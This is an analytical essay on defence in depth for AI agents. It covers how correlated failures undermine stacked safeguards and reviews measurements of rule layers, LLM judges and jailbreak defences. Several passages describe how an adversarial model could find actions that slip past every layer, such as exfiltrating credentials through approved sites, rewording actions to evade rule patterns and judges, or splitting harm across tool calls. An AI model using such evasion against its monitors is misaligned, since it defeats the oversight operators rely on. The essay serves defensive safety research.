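| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
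| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but five conditions could defeat all three, so a developer who used them together would have much less protection than the number of layers suggests. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because only the last condition on the list clearly threatens both. That condition threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

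Dung and Mai acknowledge that their analysis is exploratory, and some of the counts are debatable. For example, their discussion suggests that deception and collusion could also defeat iterated amplification, but their table counts neither against it. The table also records only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely that is, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from it. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other measures that operate outside the model, but they consider these measures promising additional layers because they differ so much from training.

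### Common causes

A single event can disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In Claude Cowork's virtual machine, a takeover of the guest's kernel might be such an event. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that these failures matter because they can cancel the benefit of redundancy.

The simplest way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model. Suppose two layers each miss with probability p, and a fraction β of each layer's misses comes from a cause that defeats both. The common cause then occurs with probability βp. Each layer also misses for reasons of its own with probability (1−β)p, and these separate misses are independent, so they coincide with probability ((1−β)p)². Adding the two routes to a joint miss gives

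P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

The result is approximate because the sum double-counts the rare cases in which both routes occur. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the common cause contributes 0.02 and the separate misses 0.0064, for a total of 0.0264. If the layers were fully independent, the joint miss rate would be 0.01. A common cause behind a fifth of each layer's misses makes that rate about 2.6 times as high.

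Extra layers soon add little. A third layer exposed to the same cause reduces the total only to about 0.0205, and no number of further layers can bring it below 0.02. Reducing β helps more. If the operator removed most of the shared dependence and β fell to 0.05, the total for two layers would be about 0.014, lower than any number of layers could achieve with the original β.

The model is crude because it assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs. In practice, a shared cause may defeat some layers and only weaken others. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety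 mechanisms and the break-up made two others ineffective, but the last, a low-voltage switch, held, so the accident fell just short of the model's worst case. Multiplying four separate failure rates would have badly underestimated the danger, although the accident also shows the value of a fourth layer.

### Shared difficulty

Two safeguards can fail together without a common cause if the same cases are hard for both. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out the mathematics of this for N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote on the output. The same reasoning applies to two safeguards meant to catch the same harmful actions.

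Let θ(x) be the chance that a layer misses case x. Suppose that two layers have the same θ and that, for any given case, their errors are independent. Both then miss case x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the cases gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two average miss rates gives the squared mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, and it can't be negative. Multiplication is therefore correct only if every case is equally hard, and otherwise it underestimates how often both safeguards miss.

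Suppose each of two layers misses 1% of the cases in one half of a test set and 19% in the other half. Each layer's average miss rate is 10%, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. The actual joint rate is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², or 1.81%. The extra 0.81 percentage points are the variance of the miss rate across cases. Even if the layers share no code, kernel or designer, a case that the first layer misses has a 95% chance of coming from the harder half, so the second layer's chance of missing it is 18.1% instead of 10%.

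The gap can be much wider when a few cases cause nearly all the failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every possible program handles 99% of the inputs correctly. A program chosen at random fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two such programs both fail on 0.37%. Multiplying the two failure rates would give about 0.003%. Adding the second program therefore removes about 36% of the failures, rather than the more than 99% that multiplication implies.

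In the extreme case, each layer always misses certain cases and always catches the rest. If two layers miss the same cases, the second adds nothing. Running the same classifier twice with fixed settings therefore adds no protection, and using two classifiers trained on similar data may add little.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a designer would need for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion runs. In a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 0.02%, five would be enough if failures were independent. With the variation in difficulty they assumed, seventeen were needed. They had no real data on how difficulty varies, so these numbers show only how large the error from assuming independence could be.

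They found that adding programs to a majority vote can make it less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on inputs that most programs get wrong. Agent safeguards usually work differently, since any one of them can block an action. Adding such a safeguard can't let more harmful actions through unless it interferes with another one, as Cowork's virtual machine did with companies' security software, but it does add false alarms.

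### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the early 1980s, many engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, and some safety-critical systems already relied on pairs of such programs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* by having 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

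The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared their answers with those of a trusted program from an earlier experiment. They counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 results differed.

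Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply only about 127 tests with multiple failures. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

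Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One task was to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and Knight and Leveson thought none of them came from the specification. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

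Knight and Leveson warned that other applications might give different results. The programs were also short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took a majority vote, the combinations were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some combinations were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Even if layers help on average, an operator still has to test the particular set in use.

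Testing can't confirm the lowest predicted failure rates. According to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers need about 4,600 consecutive failure-free tests to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. By the same reasoning, confirming Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion would take about 46 billion tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for systems that must be this reliable. Anyone who claims such a low rate for a stack of safeguards has almost certainly calculated it by multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates.

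Language models have made the question practical again because they make it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. A company could have a model write five versions of a hook and block any action that at least one rejects. But the same model might make the same mistake in all five, whereas the students had different teachers and backgrounds.

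### How different designs can do better

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to layers that find the same cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. If layer A misses case x with probability θ_A(x) and layer B misses it with probability θ_B(x), the joint miss rate is

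E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two layers tend to be weak on the same cases and negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak. In the earlier example, suppose the second layer misses 19% of the cases that are easy for the first and 1% of those that are hard for it. Each layer still misses 10% on average, but together they miss only 0.19%. That is about a fifth of the rate for independent layers and about a tenth of the rate for two layers with the same weaknesses.

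Littlewood and colleagues doubt that engineers can count on negative covariance, because they know of no way to establish it for a real system in advance. But layers built in different ways will rarely have trouble with exactly the same cases, so they should usually do better than two layers of the same design and similar quality. That is a good reason to pair a classifier with a network filter before adding a second classifier. A persuasive story in the user's prompt might get past both classifiers, but it wouldn't change the filter's list of permitted addresses.

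The two best layers don't always make the best pair. Littlewood and colleagues show that two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses can produce a more reliable system than two excellent methods with similar ones. But a very different second layer can also be so poor that a copy of the first design would work better. To choose the better pair, an operator has to know how often both layers miss the same cases, which can't be worked out from separate scores for each layer.

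Diversity can also interfere with other precautions. Airbus used different versions of flight software on several aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch mistakes in the requirements, so it used different processors instead.

### When an adversary chooses the case

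These formulas all average over a fixed mix of cases, and Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random. An agent that makes honest mistakes may fit these assumptions fairly well, but an adversarial model can choose the actions most likely to get past the safeguards.

Suppose an operator tests a reviewer and a network filter on attempts to steal the developer's credential, and nine in ten attempts send it to an unapproved server while the rest send it to a stranger's account on an approved site.

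| Destination | Share of tests | Reviewer's miss rate | Filter's miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved server | 90% | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Stranger's account on an approved site | 10% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.1009 | 0.01009 |

The two average miss rates multiply to 0.01009, which is exactly the average joint miss rate, because the reviewer is equally likely to miss either kind of attempt and the covariance is therefore zero. But an adversary who always uses the approved site succeeds one time in ten, about ten times the average rate. Even independent errors don't protect an operator against someone who can change the mix of cases.

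If every layer follows fixed rules, the adversary's choice of action determines the outcome. The operator then needs to know whether any harmful action gets past all the layers. One such action among a million would barely change the average miss rate, but an adversary needs only one. A low joint miss rate, however carefully measured, therefore doesn't make a stack of speed bumps a boundary.

Layers can still make that action harder to find. An adversary doesn't know at the start where the gaps are, and each failed attempt may alert someone. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that probability does have a place in security, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the defender is uncertain about the attacker.

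How much an extra layer helps depends on how the attacker has to work. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's thirteen root name servers, which help computers find websites and are meant to keep the service running as long as one survives. If an attacker had to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server, thirteen servers would take about thirteen times as much effort as one, which is a real gain but far less than you would get by multiplying thirteen independent failure rates. If all the servers had the same back door, the extra ones would add almost nothing. And if corrupting one server were enough to mislead the rest, each additional server would give the attacker another way in.

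Intruders also accumulate discoveries. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone repairs it, so the failure rate before the discovery is a poor guide to the rate afterward. Intruders gain even more when they share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each safeguard separately against every type of attack and choosing layers that are strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. In the table, a second reviewer might reduce the 0.10 in the approved-site row. A proxy that rejects strangers' accounts, like the one Anthropic added to Cowork, would address the weakness directly. By measuring each type, the operator can also see which row an adversary would choose, but only among the types somebody has thought of.

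### What carries over from nuclear safety

Advocates of layered safeguards for AI often cite nuclear power. Ee and colleagues quote the US nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth, which calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". They argue that the approach suits advanced AI, which, like a reactor, is complex, faces uncertain threats and could do great harm if it fails.

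The nuclear industry studies how its layers can fail together instead of simply assuming they are independent. Rausand and Lundteigen credit it with leading the study of these common-cause failures, and trace the first guidance on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study. Engineers also use layers that work on different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues caution that although this makes sensors and other equipment less likely to fail together, the software that processes their signals may still contain similar mistakes.

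The designers of the Sizewell B reactor aimed for a software-based main protection system that would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. British regulators accepted a limit of once in 1,000 after a later analysis showed that the risk would still be tolerable. Engineers can check a claim of that size by testing, without multiplying failure rates that they hope are independent.

Agent safeguards are harder to separate than reactor safeguards. Reactor designers can put backup equipment in another building with its own power supply, whereas Claude Code's permission rules and the code that starts its hooks run in the same process on the developer's laptop. Evidence about failures also goes out of date faster. A pump's failure record may stay useful for years, but a company that replaces its model every few months can't assume the new one will make the same mistakes.

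The largest difference is that an adversarial model may search for a way past every layer, while most reactor faults involve no such search. The regulator's definition refers to "potential human and mechanical failures", though it also includes access controls and physical barriers. Engineers can estimate how often a pipe will crack, but they can't estimate in the same way how often an adversarial model will find a gap, because that depends on the model's abilities and what it learns from earlier attempts.

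Searching for common causes of failure transfers much better, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the adversary's choices. An operator can check whether one stolen administrator password would disable the network filter, the reviewer and the logs together, and can give each separate credentials before an agent starts work. The operator still has to measure how often the remaining layers miss the same actions.

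## What measurements of stacked safeguards show

Measuring how often two safeguards miss the same action requires running both on the same actions. In October, Yang (2026) did this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* with fixed rules and language models acting as judges, two kinds of safeguard that companies commonly put in front of an agent's tool calls.

### The actions and the safeguards

The rule layer checks the text of a proposed action against 174 patterns from AgentTrust, a tool for checking agents' actions that Yang also developed. The four judges are Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each judge read the action's type, tool, content and parameters, and returned a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. The judges didn't see any conversation with a user, so the test can't measure how well they would catch an agent that misunderstood which branch the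 user wanted deleted.

The 1,119 actions came from three collections. Of the actions, 560 are labelled as ones a safeguard should block, 379 as ones it should allow and 180 as ones it should warn about. All the miss rates are measured on the 560 that should be blocked.

| Collection | Actions | Actions to block | Relation to the rules | Share the rules missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 300 | 129 | Tuning set for the rules | 6.2% |
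| Independent | 630 | 344 | Source of some later additions to the rules | 6.1% |
| External | 189 | 87 | Mostly cloud systems and software pipelines, which the rules do not target | 52.9% |

The rules missed 75 actions (13.4%), 46 of them in the external collection. The overall rate therefore averages very good results on familiar material with poor results on unfamiliar material.

### Whether a referral counts as a catch

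A "review" verdict refers the action to a person. Yang had no data on what that person would do, and so calculated everything under two definitions of a miss. Under the primary definition, a safeguard misses an action if the action would have run, so a referral counts as a catch. The strict definition counts a referral as a miss because the safeguard did not itself stop the action.

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the rules and the other judges each referred between 2 and 17. Under the primary definition, which counts referrals as catches, GPT-5.5's miss rate is 1.4%, by far the lowest of the four judges. Under the strict definition, which counts them as misses, its rate is 9.8%, close to Opus's 10.9%. Five of the study's conclusions changed with the definition, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better under the primary one.

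The primary definition assumes that a person stops every harmful action referred to them. This assumption is reasonable for a security team that investigates each referral, but optimistic for a developer who has stopped reading the prompts. For an agent working overnight, whether it is reasonable depends on whether the software holds the action until someone arrives or lets it proceed.

### How often two layers missed the same action

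Under the primary definition, the rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 1.4% of the harmful actions (0.134 × 0.105), or eight, would get past both. Seven did, or 1.3%.

Haiku also missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If its misses were independent of Opus's, both models would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, or about six, but they both missed 29, or 5.2%. Opus missed 49% of the actions that Haiku missed. The rules missed only 12% of the actions that Opus missed, slightly below their miss rate on all harmful actions.

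To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang converts each result into an effective number of layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If k independent layers each had a miss rate of g, they would all miss an action with probability g^k. The formula finds the k that matches the observed joint rate. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and

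n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

so the second judge added about a third of what an independent layer would have. For the rules and Opus, g is about 0.119 and n is about 2.06. Values slightly above 2 are possible because two layers can overlap less than chance predicts.

Even when layers overlap completely, n can be greater than 1. Suppose that one layer misses 50% of harmful actions, another misses 10%, and the first misses everything the second misses. The joint miss rate is 10% and g is 0.224, so n is 1.54 even though the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the value under complete overlap, called the floor, next to each result. The table gives some results under the strict definition.

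| Stack | Harmful actions that every layer missed | Effective layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The six pairs of judges fall between 1.22 and 1.44, and the four pairs that combine the rules with a judge fall between 1.86 and 2.09. The extra judges still helped, since the best judge alone missed 55 harmful actions and only 19 got past all four. But the joint miss rate was 3.4%, more than a hundred times the rate of about 0.03% predicted by multiplying the four judges' miss rates. Adding the rules reduced the 19 misses to two, which is too few to estimate the full stack's miss rate well.

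### Why accuracy did not predict what a layer added

Under the strict definition, the rules missed 13.9% of harmful actions and the judges missed 13.3% on average, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer either as an added layer. Yang tested what each would add by taking each of the four possible sets of three judges and counting the harmful actions that all three missed but the new layer caught. The totals below add up the results for all four sets, so the same action can count more than once.

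| Layer added to three judges | Miss rate alone (strict) | Extra catches (strict) | Extra catches (primary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| A different list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the full stack caught no additional harmful actions. In the external collection, all four judges had already caught every action the new rules caught. A miss rate counts every harmful action equally, but a new layer helps only with actions the existing layers miss. A vendor could therefore keep improving its rules on easy cases and truthfully report a lower miss rate each time without making its customers safer.

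The list of 50 patterns shows the opposite effect. It missed most harmful actions but caught a few that three judges had missed. Accuracy still matters, since the better rules added far more than the list did. Yang suggests that a layer's value depends on both how its mechanism differs from the others and how well it covers the kind of action in question, but four examples are too few to separate the two effects.

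The rules' advantage also depends on the definition of a miss. Under the primary definition, the rules added 31 catches and the fourth judge added 21, but 22 of the rules' 31 came from the one set of judges that did not include GPT-5.5. An operator whose judge refers doubtful cases to an attentive person would gain less from the rules.

### What the study could not establish

The most practical limitation is the rules' 52.9% miss rate on the external collection. If an operator paired the rules with a judge for that kind of work, about half of what the judge missed would still get through, even if the two layers' errors were independent. A high effective number of layers therefore doesn't mean a low joint miss rate.

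A test on another team's scripts also weakens the main result. Yang ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from the public RedCode-Exec collection. Under the strict definition, the rules missed 77% of them and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main collections. These pairs were still closer to independence than pairs of judges, which scored between 0.11 and 0.19, but multiplying their miss rates would have badly underestimated how often both missed the same script.

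Even on the main collections, Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not show that they were independent. The planned test used the odds ratio, which is 1 when two layers' misses are unrelated, and required 90% confidence that it was between 0.5 and 2. None of the four rule-judge pairs passed after correction for multiple tests. For the rules and GPT-5.5, under the primary definition, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is compatible with anything from fewer shared misses than chance to a strong correlation. All four pairs passed a looser test, but so did two judges whose misses were clearly correlated, so that test could not establish independence either. The difference between rule-judge pairs and judge-judge pairs is also clear only when all three collections are combined.

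The study also could not identify why the judges missed the same actions. They might share a weakness, or some actions might be hard for any judge. Yang estimated an action's difficulty from how often the layers outside a given pair missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the estimate and how a miss was defined. Pairs of judges missed concealed commands, such as encoded ones, together less often than other commands, even though concealment was a suspected shared weakness. However, no pair had more than three joint misses of concealed commands. An operator therefore can't tell from this study whether a judge with different training would fix the problem.

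Individual miss rates changed a lot between model versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions under the primary definition, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had sent to Opus 5, and in 36 of them the change was visible only in the record of which model had served each call. In the later run, with every Claude version fixed, pairs of judges still scored between 1.20 and 1.37 under the strict definition, and the rules paired with a judge scored between 1.88 and 2.18. The overall pattern seems more stable than any single model's miss rate.

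### Judges from different vendors

Under the strict definition, using judges from two different companies was no better than using two Claude models. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections and found that DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 together were equivalent to 1.26 layers, while DeepSeek and the rules were equivalent to 1.83.

Other researchers have found similar correlations in tasks that have nothing to do with agents. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth as

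9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

This number describes the information in a vote, so it isn't directly comparable with Yang's effective layers. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The most relevant result for safeguards is that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of these questions may have been ambiguous, with people also disagreeing on them, but grouping the questions by how much people disagreed explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy.

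Whether two models come from the same company seems to have surprisingly little effect on how often they make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When two models from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points. One explanation, from Ghanem (2026) in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is that vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base models and evaluate their models on the same tests.

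These results are less discouraging for stacked safeguards than for panels that vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Any one safeguard in a stack can usually block an action, so the 98.4% figure is closer to what a stack of judges could achieve, though with more false alarms.

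It is unclear whether better models will make more independent judges. In the HELM comparison, more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, and Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues that found errors became more correlated as models became more capable. Correlated errors could also weaken review when the agent and its judge are similar models, because the judge may accept mistakes the agent tends to make. Ghanem proposes testing for this by comparing how often a reviewer misses flaws made by the model it reviews with how often it misses flaws from other sources.

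### Programs written by several models

Research on generated programs gives some evidence in the other direction. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Among programs that passed basic tests, those from stronger models had less similar failures, perhaps because these models avoided simple mistakes that weaker ones shared.

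On average, a single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91% of the time. The gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the programming language helped only a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. The best pairing of models was right 97% of the time, but the stronger of the two was right 98% of the time by itself.

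Those results, though based on voting, are evidence against having one model write several versions of a hook. Programs that fail in different ways can also share an underlying mistake. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 faulty programs that failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. An adversary who understood that fault might construct an input that defeated most of them at once.

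Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) are more optimistic in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Even so, voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures.

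Ron and colleagues conclude that the technique is useful in practice, which is reasonable for a company that would otherwise use one average program. But if the failures had been independent, a group of three versions would have failed, on average, less than once in a million tests. Both studies show that extra versions help, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would predict.

### Safeguards under attack

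*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards against an attacker that adapts, whereas nobody in the studies of judges and programs above was trying to make the layers fail. The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and used a search program to rewrite 100 harmful requests until the model answered them. The paper's first version reported correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 for the fifteen pairs of safeguards that they could measure. Yang cites that range as similar to the correlations between judges of agent actions.

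The revised version, titled *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, undermines that comparison. Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge that in an earlier version some searches could repeat one another because they shared random numbers. They separated the searches and added a control, in which they ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards. Success on each request had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. The fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the strongest one had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, so none stood out from the control. The safeguards did tend to fail on the same requests, but mainly because some requests were easier than others to get past this model.

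Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked six of the safeguards as a single stack, leaving out the strongest. The attack succeeded on 57.3% of requests, whereas attacks in separate tests had defeated all six on only 47.3%. They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but randomness in the search for a successful attack could explain much of it. One attack on the unprotected model succeeded 74% of the time. With a correlation of 0.62 between their results, two separate attacks would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The estimate from separate tests would therefore be about seven points too low even with no safeguards, which is close to the gaps they found for pairs. Either way, an operator can't reliably calculate a stack's strength from separate tests and has to attack the whole stack.

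The strongest safeguard, a separate model that screens requests and answers, reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. All seven safeguards together reduced it to 2.3%, too little below 3% to distinguish from chance. But the full stack refused 83% of comparable harmless requests, compared with 26% for the screening model alone. The other six safeguards therefore made the product much less usable and added little measurable protection.

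### Which results apply to an adversarial model

The same experiment shows that a safeguard can do well in ordinary tests and fail under attack. One safeguard, which reads the model's internal activity, blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording but none after the search rewrote them. A filter for unnatural text blocked every prompt with a string of optimised characters attached but no prompt written in fluent sentences. The screening model, which had looked robust, let through 19% of attacks when Alotaibi and colleagues had another language model rewrite the requests, although that attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts.

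Yang and Kohli measured correlations in ordinary errors, but the results are still a warning about an adversarial model. If two judges miss many of the same actions when nobody is trying to fool them, a model that is trying can start with those actions. The favourable result for combining rules with a judge doesn't carry over in the same way, because an agent that learned the rules could word an action so that no pattern matched it and write the same text to mislead the judge. Yang warns that a value near 2 offers no assurance against an attack aimed at the actions that both layers miss, of which there were seven in the main comparison.

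Of these studies, only the jailbreak experiment had an attacker that adapted to the safeguards, but its setup differs from the problem of a misbehaving agent. The attacker was an outside program trying to extract a harmful answer in a single exchange, and the protected models were small and old. An adversarial agent could spread a harmful action over many tool calls. None of these studies measured how often rules and a judge would both miss such an agent's actions.
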